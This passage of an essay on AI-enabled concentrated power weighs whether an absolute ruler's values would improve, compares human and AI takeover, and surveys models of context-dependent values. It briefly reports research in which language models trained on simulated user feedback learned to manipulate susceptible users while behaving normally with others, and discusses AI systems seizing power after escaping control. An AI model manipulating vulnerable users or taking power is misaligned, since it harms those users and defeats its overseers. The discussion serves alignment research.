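where *B* is the benefit to them, *C* is the cost to the ruler, and *w* is how much the ruler cares about them compared with himself. A noble with *w* = 0.01 won't spend 100 roubles to give his serfs something worth 1,000 to them, because he values their gain at only 10. If an AI cuts the cost to one rouble, he will. His conduct improves a lot although his values are the same, so this part of the argument doesn't need secure power to purify anybody.

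It does need *w* to be above zero. In a published debate with Herd, a writer called cousin_it pointed out that the early United States didn't need Native Americans for anything, and treated them terribly. Herd answered that it wanted their land, and that a ruler with a galaxy to spare wouldn't. But a ruler that rich, cousin_it argued, could also design new creatures he likes better than us. The ruler also judges what counts as a benefit, so a ruler who cares about everyone might force conversion therapy on gay people, believing it was for their own good.

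Abundance also leaves some sacrifices as large as ever. An AI can make food almost free, but a ruler who enjoys being obeyed must give that up to free people. Thane Ruthenis, another of Habryka's readers, thinks plenty of people enjoy frightening others as well as being admired, and that many want there to be a group they are allowed to be cruel to. He would rather humanity went extinct than have Putin control such an AI.

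Habryka replies that a ruler with these tastes might not cause much suffering. He says that the ideal animal for producing meat would be a mass of fat and muscle without a mind, and that an admirer or victim designed from scratch would probably also lack whatever makes people suffer. A reader objected that Habryka applies this reasoning only to bad outcomes. If a ruler who wants terrified subjects would settle for mindless imitations, one who wants happy subjects might too, and then the future would contain very little happiness.

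### Whether security makes people kinder

Herd's claim that secure power improves values as well as conduct rests on the ideas that people's character depends heavily on their circumstances and that it changes more over a lifetime than most of us expect. On this view, secure power is the safest circumstance there could be, so a ruler's defensive and competitive instincts should fade. The ruler would still hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, but Herd thinks people grow by hearing criticism from a position of safety, with honest advisers.

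In some experiments, leaders who were afraid of losing their position behaved worse, which supports the part of Herd's claim about fear. But in Rus's experiment, powerful leaders took more for themselves when they didn't expect to explain their decisions. Absolute power removes both the fear and the need to explain, and no experiment has shown which effect would be larger. The approach-inhibition theory predicts that secure power loosens restraint more than insecure power does, which could be good or bad depending on what the ruler was holding back. All of this evidence is about conduct, mostly over an hour or so, while Herd's claim is about character over decades.

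The historical evidence is no clearer. One reader noted that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became more brutal as the checks on them disappeared. Herd can answer that these rulers still feared plots, so their power was not secure. A critic compared his position to saying that real dictatorship has never been tried. If fear of plots rules out these cases, it is hard to see what any dictator's record could show about the effects of secure power.

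A weaker version of the claim can be tested, because some rulers have been much safer than others. If security improves people, rulers who faced little danger should have become kinder over time. One participant in these debates looked at hereditary rulers with fairly untroubled lives and judged that about half ruled well, while the rest favoured the nobles around them and neglected everyone else. That was a quick look without a comparison group, but a careful version would be more useful than further argument about Stalin. New autocrats tend to behave well until they feel secure, as selectorate theory predicts, and this is evidence against Herd's view.

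Safety might also make a ruler complacent. Another reader of the debate argued that comfort has this effect, and that people usually make moral progress because something is wrong with their lives. The reader compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces no difficulty unless he requests one. Such a child probably wouldn't grow into the best version of himself.

Physical safety also does not end rivalry. The researcher David Althaus suggests that competition for status, in which one person can gain only if another loses, could become more common as scarcity decreases. Herd, replying to a reader who raised a similar worry, agreed that social standing would still matter to a ruler, but thought that the easiest way to be popular is to give people what they want.

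### Whether an actual ruler would reflect

Habryka's essay is about what Putin would want if he knew more and had thought about it for a very long time. That is a separate question from whether Putin, given absolute power, would ever do that thinking. Zach Stein-Perlman, who read the essay, was more worried about the second question, since people don't like changing their minds and may not listen to an AI that tells them they are wrong. Habryka agreed that in most of the ways Putin might gain such power, the result would be much stupider than the one he had described.

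The answers to the two questions can differ widely. Suppose a ruler who reflects carefully has a 90% chance of producing a good future, and one who doesn't has a 50% chance. If a ruler has a 30% chance of reflecting carefully, the overall chance of a good future is only 62%.

Habryka still expects that Putin would eventually reflect on his values if he had a capable and loyal AI. He thinks Putin understands the value of intelligence and probably doesn't want to die, so Putin would have centuries to make himself wiser and would have to make an effort to stay the same. One reader replied that Putin could become far more intelligent without ever questioning his values.

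Having plenty of time helps less than it seems to. The reader who compared the ruler to a three-year-old thought Herd was imagining a small chance each day that the ruler asks for the kind of help that leads to wisdom, so that he is almost certain to ask in the end. But he might first ask for something that stops him from ever wanting that help. If the daily chance of the wise request is *ε* and the daily chance of the other is *δ*, the chance that the wise one comes first is

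*ε* / (*ε* + *δ*).

If *ε* is 1 in 1,000 and *δ* is 1 in 250, it is 20%. A longer life makes him more likely to make one of the requests, but has almost no effect on which he makes first.

Rulers have always wanted yes-men and will want a yes-man AI, according to cousin_it. Herd thinks a very capable AI would flatter the ruler only if he asked it to, and that he would remember asking. Herd doesn't expect someone who seizes control to be weak enough to blind himself deliberately. In a footnote, though, Herd concedes that leaders gather flatterers, stick to bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that they may tell their AI to be sycophantic. Khrushchev's eagerness for good news about meat production suggests the footnote is more realistic than the main text.

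Another such request would be to make the ruler's present values permanent. Herd thinks this is unlikely because it means giving up freedom. Some of Habryka's readers think it could be rational, because a person who wants something now has a reason to make sure they keep wanting it. A religious ruler might do it to avoid losing his faith.

In a May 2026 reply to Habryka, someone imagined Hitler gaining perfect knowledge and perfect control over his own mind. If the knowledge comes first, he learns that Jews didn't cause the problems he blamed on them, and he stops hating them. If the control comes first, he may worry that his values will drift and make the hatred permanent before he learns the truth. Somebody objected that it never makes sense to make an attitude permanent if it only serves other goals. That is true for someone who knows the attitude depends on a factual belief, but the imagined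 Hitler may not know yet that his hatred does.

The same writer suggests that kindness and cruelty could be acquired tastes. Most people dislike beer or blue cheese at first. Those who persist often come to love the taste and are glad they persisted, while those who give up don't miss it. If ruling works like this, a president might be content to keep giving orders if she spent her first century giving them, and just as content to stop if she spent it among friends. This difference would appear as spread in CEV only if CEV extrapolated her along both paths.

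### What reflection would leave in place

Suppose the ruler does reflect. Habryka claims that nearly all people would then want a world full of happy, interesting people. Even autocrats have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty. He doesn't think all intelligent minds would end up with the same values, and he allows that people's values might still end up far apart.

Habryka considers hatred the most serious objection. A ruler who hates a man called Bob might torture him forever, but the rest of the universe might still be happy. To outweigh that happiness, the ruler would have to create and torture trillions of copies of Bob, and Habryka thinks very few people would want to. A reader answered that an obsessive hater would, because once Bob's pain is as great as it can be, the only way to hurt him more is to make more copies, and no number is ever enough. Habryka sees this as a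 compulsion that people would want to lose if they thought about it. The reader replied that a hater might realize that losing it would spare Bob some pain, and arrange his own reflection to keep the hatred.

Ruthenis worried instead that a selfish ruler might save nearly all the universe's resources to prolong his own life, and keep only a small court that lives and dies at his whim. There would then be no vast happy civilisation to outweigh the cruelty. Habryka answered that most people want children and want their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the universe.

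Both sides are guessing about how common cruel values are. Habryka puts the chance that Putin actively wants to torture people at about 3%. The May reply's guess is that between 5% and 50% of all people value the suffering of others for its own sake.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents thought that humanity should build a hell if there isn't one already, so that the wicked suffer for all time, and also chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% gave all three answers.

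These are quick answers to a questionnaire, and some respondents may have meant only that they strongly disapprove of evil. But the survey reveals a motive that the optimistic argument mostly omits. Someone who thinks justice requires eternal punishment isn't acting from fear or scarcity, so secure power wouldn't remove that motive.

Habryka thinks work of this kind greatly exaggerates how fixed such people are. He says most people who behave like fanatics do so because those around them do, and that they mellow when their surroundings change or others push back. That is plausible for ordinary believers but less reassuring about an absolute ruler, who chooses the people around him and need not tolerate dissent.

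Today's moral agreement is also weak evidence that people's values would converge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that people with very different worldviews all value health, wealth and autonomy, but doesn't find this a convincing reason to expect convergence. One reason for doubt is that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree that they are valuable and still disagree about what to use them for. The experiments on power don't test whether values would converge, since none of them gave people better information and years to think it over.

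### Whether a human ruler would be better than an AI

Habryka would much rather have Putin's extrapolated values shape the future than those of a current AI model left to itself. In his comparison of human and AI takeover for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson tentatively leans the other way.

Davidson first expects that AI systems will, on average, live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, whereas developers train AI models to be helpful and honest and can monitor them far more closely. He acknowledges that future systems will get more of their training from tasks that reward only success, which could make them less kind.

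But we have to ask what kind of person or AI would take over the world, since neither would be a random one. An AI that seizes power has escaped its developers' control, so their attempt to give it good values may have failed too. Davidson thinks that this second failure is only moderately likely, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and cooperation than on their long-term goals. A person who seizes power is more likely than average to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They might also be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to be. He also expects human rulers to make more disastrous mistakes than AI rulers, unless they follow an AI's advice.

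Davidson accepts part of the optimistic argument. He thinks people with these traits might behave better once their power was safe, because they often harm others when it is useful, and it would be less useful to someone who already ruled the world. His disagreement with Habryka is therefore smaller than it looks. Davidson is comparing actual rulers and AI systems, while Habryka imagines a ruler who has had every chance to become wiser.

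### How many people should hold power

Herd favours a single ruler, or preferably a small cooperative group, partly because he fears what would happen if millions of people had AI that could invent new weapons. Safety would then require, he argues, either a defence against every such weapon or surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold absolute power anyway. His opponent cousin_it thinks defences would improve along with the weapons, and that governments' AI systems could contain anyone developing weapons in a basement. Both would prefer that nobody build such AI yet, or that it follow human morality rather than one person's orders.

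Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates that the chance of a nearly ideal future is highest when between ten thousand and a million people share power, assuming that they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. Even a million is only about one in 8,000 of the people now alive.

The first part of the model has three types of people. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds. "Rivals" want as much of the universe for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched space. "Easygoers" are content with a pleasant life in our galaxy and don't care what happens further away. The bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies between them, so with *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future has *B* / (*B* + *R*) of its possible value.

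If a share *p* of people are bodhisattvas and a share *q* are rivals, the expected value with *N* people in power is

*p* / (*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the group includes at least one person who cares about distant galaxies. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the results are as follows:

| People in power | Expected share of the best possible future |
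|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

Adding people to the group helps until it probably includes a bodhisattva, and makes little difference after that. The group size needed depends on how rare bodhisattvas are, and Forethought's estimates range from one person in four to one in a million.

The second part concerns moral public goods, which Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* defines as things many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each person gets 1 unit of satisfaction from spending a dollar on their own projects, and *m* units from every dollar that anyone spends on the public good. If all *N* people agree to move a dollar each to the public good, each person loses 1 unit and gains *mN*, so the deal is worthwhile when *N* is at least 1/*m*. If people care a thousandth as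 much about the public good as about their own projects, the group needs at least 1,000 people. Forethought guesses that *m* is between one in a million and 1, which is another reason to prefer up to a million people.

Larger groups also reflect better in this model, because people with power can contradict one another without fear. Forethought expects most of the benefit of escaping flatterers to come from the first 10 to 100 people. It expects some further benefit from expanding the group to about 10,000, which would bring in people with rare moral insights. The main drawback is that a larger group is more likely to include a "destroyer" who would ruin everything if they could. If between one in 10⁴ and one in 10⁸ people are destroyers, and one is enough to ruin everything, the best group size in the first part of the model falls to about 10,000.

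Nearly all of these inputs are guesses. The members of a small group that seizes power would be much more alike than the model assumes, since they might all come from one company or government. The model also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of worse people to seize it. For these reasons, Forethought thinks the best number is probably higher.

A single ruler scores very low in Forethought's model, but this doesn't contradict Habryka, because the two measure success differently. A galaxy of happy people in an otherwise empty universe is a wonderful outcome compared with extinction, but it has only a tiny fraction of the value possible under the model.

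They do differ from Herd on whether a ruler's own wants ever run out. In the formula for public goods, her wants never run out, so a lone ruler with *m* = 0.01 spends everything on herself, because a dollar is always worth a hundred times as much to her that way. Herd's claim that weak goodwill is enough holds only if she eventually has all she wants. That may well happen with food and palaces, but it is less likely if she wants copies of herself or wants to outrank everyone else.

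## Treating values as dependent on context

The same woman may rank possible futures differently as a citizen, as a ruler who fears a coup, and as a ruler whom nobody can remove. If her favourite future is different in each position, a scheme that assumes fixed values has to treat at least two of her rankings as errors. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have instead built models in which the value of an outcome *x*, written *v*(*x* | *c*), depends on the context *c*, and they look for what stays the same across contexts.

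### If-then profiles

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that personality tests are poor at predicting what people do in particular situations, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.3. Some readers concluded that personality hardly exists. In 1995 Mischel and Yuichi Shoda offered a different explanation, based partly on six weeks of records from a summer camp of how each child behaved when, for example, another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive overall even if one lashed out mainly when teased and the other mainly when warned. These patterns, which Mischel and Shoda called if-then profiles, were fairly stable. In their model a child has one lasting network of beliefs, feelings and goals, and different situations activate different parts of it.

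A person's values could have a profile too. Perhaps the president who promised to serve two terms has always cared about peaceful handovers when she feels safe and about beating her enemies when she feels threatened. Her values then depend on context in a predictable way, and holding office hasn't changed her. Value drift would mean that the profile itself had changed. If her old values came back when she returned to private life, that would suggest a stable profile, and if they didn't, it would suggest drift.

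The philosopher John Doris drew a more radical conclusion in *Lack of Character* (2002). He argued for situationism, the view that few people have broad traits such as honesty or compassion, and that most have only narrow ones tied to particular circumstances. In one experiment he relied on, 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up some papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. Later attempts to repeat this result failed. In a 1973 study that seems more reliable, 63% of seminary students with time to spare stopped to help a man slumped in a doorway, compared with 10% of those in a hurry.

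Critics such as Rachana Kamtekar and Gopal Sreenivasan replied that character includes how a person understands a situation and weighs reasons, which a single act doesn't reveal. A student who rushes past may care about the man and also about the people he has promised to meet. Because the experiments measured conduct, they show that small changes in circumstances can change what people do, but they can't show that people's values vary.

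Later work has softened the dispute. In 2001 the psychologist William Fleeson had people report their behaviour several times a day. Each person's behaviour varied a great deal from hour to hour, but their average was very stable from week to week. So people can have broad traits and still be strongly affected by their situation. These stable averages are of little help in extrapolating a ruler's values, since she may make her most important decision in a situation very unlike her usual ones.

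### Comparisons that never reverse

Economists face a similar problem when people's choices contradict one another. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed counting one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available, however the choice is framed. Suppose a customer always picks tea over coffee, but picks cake over fruit only when the menu lists cake first. The rule counts tea as better for her than coffee, but doesn't rank cake and fruit.

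If she would pick an option in at least one situation that counts, the rule never ranks another option available in that situation above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property draws fewer distinctions. They also prove that the rankings never form a cycle, so if *A* ranks above *B* and *B* above *C*, then *C* doesn't rank above *A*. The more situations count, the more often choices conflict and the fewer pairs of options the rule can rank.

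To apply the rule, we have to separate the options from the circumstances of choosing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. If a planner chooses a car for someone, the car's colour stays the same, so colour is part of the option. The moment when that person would choose does not carry over, so it is a circumstance of choosing. On this test, whether the president goes to prison after leaving office is part of the option. Being in office while she decides is a circumstance of choosing, and if it affects her answer, her choices give conflicting guidance.

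Economists have since used parts of this framework to study, for instance, taxes that shoppers fail to notice.

### Past and future selves

Another approach is to weigh a person's conflicting evaluations against one another. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that someone making a decision should add up how her past, present and future selves value each option, giving each self a weight. With weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, the overall value of *x* is

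*w*₁*v*(*x* | *c*₁) + *w*₂*v*(*x* | *c*₂) + …

The present self decides how much weight each self's values get, and Pettigrew thinks reason allows a wide range of weights. He gives past selves some claim on us because we benefit from sacrifices they made. If the president's younger self spent years campaigning for a country in which presidents leave office when their terms end, then on this view the president owes her something. But the president sets the weights, and in her eighth year she may not feel very indebted.

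Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider an AI system that serves someone whose preferences change, partly because of what the system does. In their model, the reward for an action depends on the person's "cognitive state", which covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. They compare eight ways to decide whose evaluations the system should satisfy. Six of them are:

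| Evaluations that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the system for making them easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores their earlier objections completely |
| The person's at the start | Can entrench whatever they happened to want |
| Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on that |
| One set that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
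| Every set they could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

Of the other two schemes, one forbids the system from influencing the person's preferences, and the other makes it consider only the next step. Carroll and colleagues group CEV with the schemes that treat one set of evaluations as correct.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into someone who does. His first exposure scores −100 and each later one +100. If the system adds up his evaluations at each moment, the total is positive from the third exposure onwards, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

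Counting only Bob's original evaluations would protect him, but the same rule can fail in other cases. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that counts only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. High office could be similar. A candidate may want very much to be president, and becoming president may end her wish to go home.

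Carroll and colleagues' proposal resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule. The system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of evaluations the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that no other improves on under every set of evaluations.

Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained language models on feedback from simulated users to test the danger of satisfying whatever people say they want. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest.

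### Moral graphs

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, attach values to contexts. They think averaging people's values discards knowledge of which values suit which circumstances. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, where the person considers paying attention to them part of living well. This excludes slogans and mere means to an end. Their moral graph links two values when most participants who compared them thought one was wiser than the other in a given context, such as advising someone in distress.

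They tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot interviewed each person about how an AI should answer one of three difficult requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants then read short stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Their judgments produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle. About 89% of participants thought their own value had been placed fairly, including people whose value had not ranked highest. On abortion, the value most often described by women with relevant experience rose in the ranking as more people took part.

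This is impressive agreement on a divisive subject, but a language model wrote the stories, so it may have made some changes of mind look wiser than others. Klingefjord and colleagues also say their method isn't well suited to conflicts over power in which one side can gain only if the other loses.

Their contexts also differ from *c*, because they describe the situation participants are judging, such as "When advising someone in distress", rather than the position participants judge from. That position was much the same for all of them, since they were members of the public answering questions online. A moral graph could therefore record what ordinary people think a president should care about when her term ends, without showing whether they would still think so as president. Researchers could also ask former heads of state, but if their answers differed, we wouldn't know whether they had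 learned something in office or whether it had spoiled their judgement.

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include the inventors of moral graphs, extend the idea to markets, negotiations between AI agents, and regulation. They want AI systems to record why people value things, so that the systems can distinguish a change of values that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

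### One ruler in three contexts

To compare the methods, suppose the president can hand power back, keep it and share the benefits with everyone, or keep it and favour her allies. She scores each option from 0 to 10 in each of the three contexts, with the same information and the same fully described outcomes each time. The scores are invented.

| Option | As a citizen | Under contested power | Under secure power |
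|---|---|---|---|
| Hand power back | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Keep it and share the benefits | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Keep it and favour allies | 0 | 8 | 3 |

She would choose a different option in each context. As a citizen she would hand power back, if her power were contested she would favour her allies, and if it were secure she would share.

When the three contexts are weighted equally, sharing has the highest average score, at 6.67, compared with 5.33 for handing power back and 3.67 for favouring allies. Sharing stays ahead under fairly large changes in the weights. If the two kinds of power split the remaining weight evenly, handing power back scores highest only when the citizen's scores get more than half of the total weight. Favouring allies scores highest only when contested power gets more than two thirds.

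The result is more fragile if the scores aren't on a common scale. If we double all the citizen's scores, handing power back ties with sharing. If we more than double them, handing power back wins. We can't determine from the president's rankings whether to double them.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the options. When she has a consistent ranking in each context, as here, the rule places one option above another only if she prefers it in every context. Applied to all three contexts, it rules out nothing, because each option in any pair is preferred in at least one context. If we leave out contested power, she ranks favouring allies last in both remaining contexts, so the rule excludes that option but can't choose between the other two. If we instead leave out her ranking as a citizen, she prefers sharing power to handing it back in both remaining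 contexts, so a scheme that consulted her only as a ruler would never recommend handing power back.

Carroll and colleagues' rule gives a definite answer, but it depends on what happens if the AI does nothing. If she would leave office on schedule, neither alternative passes, because the citizen objects to both. If she would go on favouring her allies, handing power back and sharing it both fail under contested power. With all three contexts included, the rule keeps whichever option is already the default.

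The scores for secure power are the most speculative, because they assume that a ruler with nothing to fear becomes generous. If security makes her indulge her friends instead, the 9 for sharing and the 3 for favouring allies swap places. Favouring allies then has the highest equally weighted average, at 5.67, compared with 5.33 for handing power back and 4.67 for sharing. Unanimity across citizen and secure power still rules out one option, which is now sharing.

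### Who decides which contexts count

Since so much depends on which contexts we include, we need a reason to include or exclude them, and the numbers don't provide one. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical example can describe manipulation or welcome help, depending on the story that goes with it. If the column for contested power instead described a patient before treatment for paranoia, hardly anyone would want to count it.

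The president's **own endorsement** may not settle which version of her to trust, because each version may endorse itself, as with idealised selves. Asking her again doesn't help, as Bernheim and Rangel explain, because a choice between her choices is also made in some context, and so is a choice between those.

Her opinion is more informative when she trusts a ranking from a context other than the one she is in. If she would trust the citizen's ranking both when frightened and when secure, that is evidence in its favour. We could therefore count only her opinions of rankings from other contexts, as an election might forbid candidates to vote for themselves. But she might trust only her present self in every context, and then this method would give no answer.

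**Judgement before power** would make the citizen's scores decisive, so she would hand power back. There is a good case for this, because she made her promise before she had power, other people relied on it, and she had less to gain then from deceiving herself. Bernheim and Rangel derive a result that seems to support it. They consider someone who keeps overvaluing immediate pleasure, and count only plans that she commits to in full at a single moment. The best spending plan for her is then the one she would choose at the start. But the first self's choice prevails because nobody can observe what later selves would choose for the past, which they can no longer affect. The result therefore follows from missing information and doesn't show that early judgement is wiser.

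People's judgement before they gain power can also be bad. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns. Similarly, a politician who grew up despising a minority might lose the prejudice after years of governing with its leaders, and a rule that defers to the values he held before gaining power would restore it. The rule also gives no guidance about a hereditary monarch, who may never have been an ordinary citizen.

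Counting only the values people hold in **conditions free of threat** would exclude those they hold while their power is contested. In the original example, that rules out favouring allies, which seems sensible. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, as when American visitors to Britain look the wrong way before crossing the road. This would exclude the choices of a president whose ministers have invented a coup, but not those of one who correctly believes that her generals are plotting. To exclude the second president's choices as well, we have to say that fear distorts what people care about even when the threat is real, which is plausible but is a judgement about values.

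Excluding situations in which a leader is threatened can also exclude those in which she is restrained. A president who might lose an election, or who expects to explain herself to a hostile parliament, is under a mild threat. If we exclude these situations along with coups, we are left mainly with her values in office when nobody can stop her. A narrower rule might exclude fear for her life or freedom but keep the prospect of criticism and defeat. Somebody would have to decide which threats to exclude, and she would have an interest in that decision.

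Under the test of **agreement with others**, a context counts if the people her decision affects could accept the judgements she makes from it. Favouring allies would probably fail, because everyone else loses by it. I think this is the best of the four tests for deciding what an AI should do on a ruler's behalf, because it doesn't rely on the ruler to judge her own fitness. But it brings in other people's values. If everyone agrees that she should go home, that is a strong reason for her to go, but not evidence that she wants to. The agreement also has to be freely given. Dozens of people in Ryazan signed statements denying the meat fraud, but officials had organised the signatures.

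All four tests are open to Carlsmith's objection that choosing how to idealise someone is a value judgement. Edelman and colleagues raise the same objection to economists' attempts to clean up people's preferences.

### Whether a true preference lies beneath the contexts

One reason to compare contexts is the hope of finding an underlying preference that the contexts distort. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that such a preference exists. They argue that economists who correct people's choices to recover it picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how this agent thinks or why we should believe in it.

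Their first example is an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and said what they would sell it for. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It seems irrational for the framing to matter so much, but we can't conclude from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Another example is closer to the president's case. Workers chose a snack to receive a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often when they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them would have been hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. Hunger at the moment of choosing shouldn't affect what is good to eat next week, but the inconsistency doesn't show whether an apple or a chocolate bar is the rational choice. If power works like hunger, a president's changed answer may be just as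 inconsistent with her old one, without either being the mistake.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When two suppliers offer exactly the same electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff is wrong by an objective standard. A president who stays in office because of fabricated reports is like this customer, but one who knows the facts and wants different things in different contexts is more like the students with the mugs.

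Thoma (2020) considers the critique powerful, but *The Econ within or the Econ above* answers it by defending purified preferences without an inner agent. The paper appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. On such a view, we can ask what the president's ranking would look like if it were coherent, without having to find a hidden ranking in her head. But she could become coherent by adopting any of the three columns.

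*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result and identifies four assumptions behind economists' definitions of welfare. One is that what is good for a person doesn't vary with context. Another is consumer sovereignty, roughly the idea that her own choices decide what is good for her. If her choices vary with context, we can't fully keep both assumptions. Extrapolation usually keeps the first and overrules some of her choices. Someone who takes context-dependence seriously could instead keep the second and accept that different things are good for her as a citizen and as a ruler, but an AI would still need to know which of them to serve.

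In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) raise a similar doubt about whole societies. They reject the idea that people share a deep hidden objective that would end their disagreements once they discovered it, and cite Yudkowsky's 2004 paper as an example of that idea. In their view, societies hold together because they have ways to settle conflicts among people who continue to disagree. People learn what is appropriate with friends, at work or among strangers, and these standards are often arbitrary and change over time. Aiming for a single set of values may therefore mean that one group imposes its own.

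This could also apply within one person's life. A term limit settles a conflict between someone's values as a candidate and as president without deciding which are their real values. But Leibo and colleagues think approval and disapproval do much to maintain such standards, and a ruler with secure power can ignore disapproval. They also accept that the same process can maintain bad behaviour. Their theory explains how people who depend on one another manage to live together, so it offers less guidance about someone who no longer depends on anybody.

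### Fixed values and mistaken beliefs

The simplest objection is that values don't depend on context. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that our many specific values follow from a smaller number of basic ones, together with our beliefs about what leads to what. For example, Miriam wants a vaccination because she doesn't want to get the flu and believes the vaccine will help. If she became convinced that it didn't work, she would stop wanting it, but her basic values would stay the same.

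Some of the variation in the president's scores could arise in the same way. Suppose she always values a well-governed country at 10 and going to prison at −8. As a citizen, she expects a handover to lead to good government and no prison, so she scores it 10. Under contested power, she expects her rivals to govern well but jail her, which gives 10 − 8 = 2. Under secure power, she no longer fears prison but now thinks any successor has only a 40% chance of governing well, which gives 0.4 × 10 = 4. These are the three scores in the table, and her basic values are the same throughout.

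In the example, her information and the outcomes were the same in every context, which rules this explanation out. We can't assume the same of real rulers, so a defender of fixed values can say that we should look for differences in belief and circumstance first. The fixed-values model is also simpler, because it explains the three scores for a handover with two basic values and some beliefs that we can investigate separately, whereas the context-dependent model lists a score for each context. Carroll and colleagues' model can't help us choose between the two explanations, because its cognitive states combine beliefs with preferences.

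The fixed-values model leaves open what to do about mistaken beliefs. De Font-Reaulx asks, without answering, whether an AI should help a person smoke if they want to only because they wrongly think it is harmless. If the AI should correct such beliefs, as extrapolation does, the president's case is easy as long as her values are fixed. Once she knows the truth about her successor and has a credible guarantee of her freedom, her score for a handover should return to 10.

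If her score stays low, a defender of fixed values can attribute it to another belief, perhaps that the guarantee is worthless or that the reforms need one more year. Such explanations are sometimes right, and we can check them one at a time. But if she replaces every belief we correct with a new one that also favours staying, it becomes simpler to conclude that she wants to stay.
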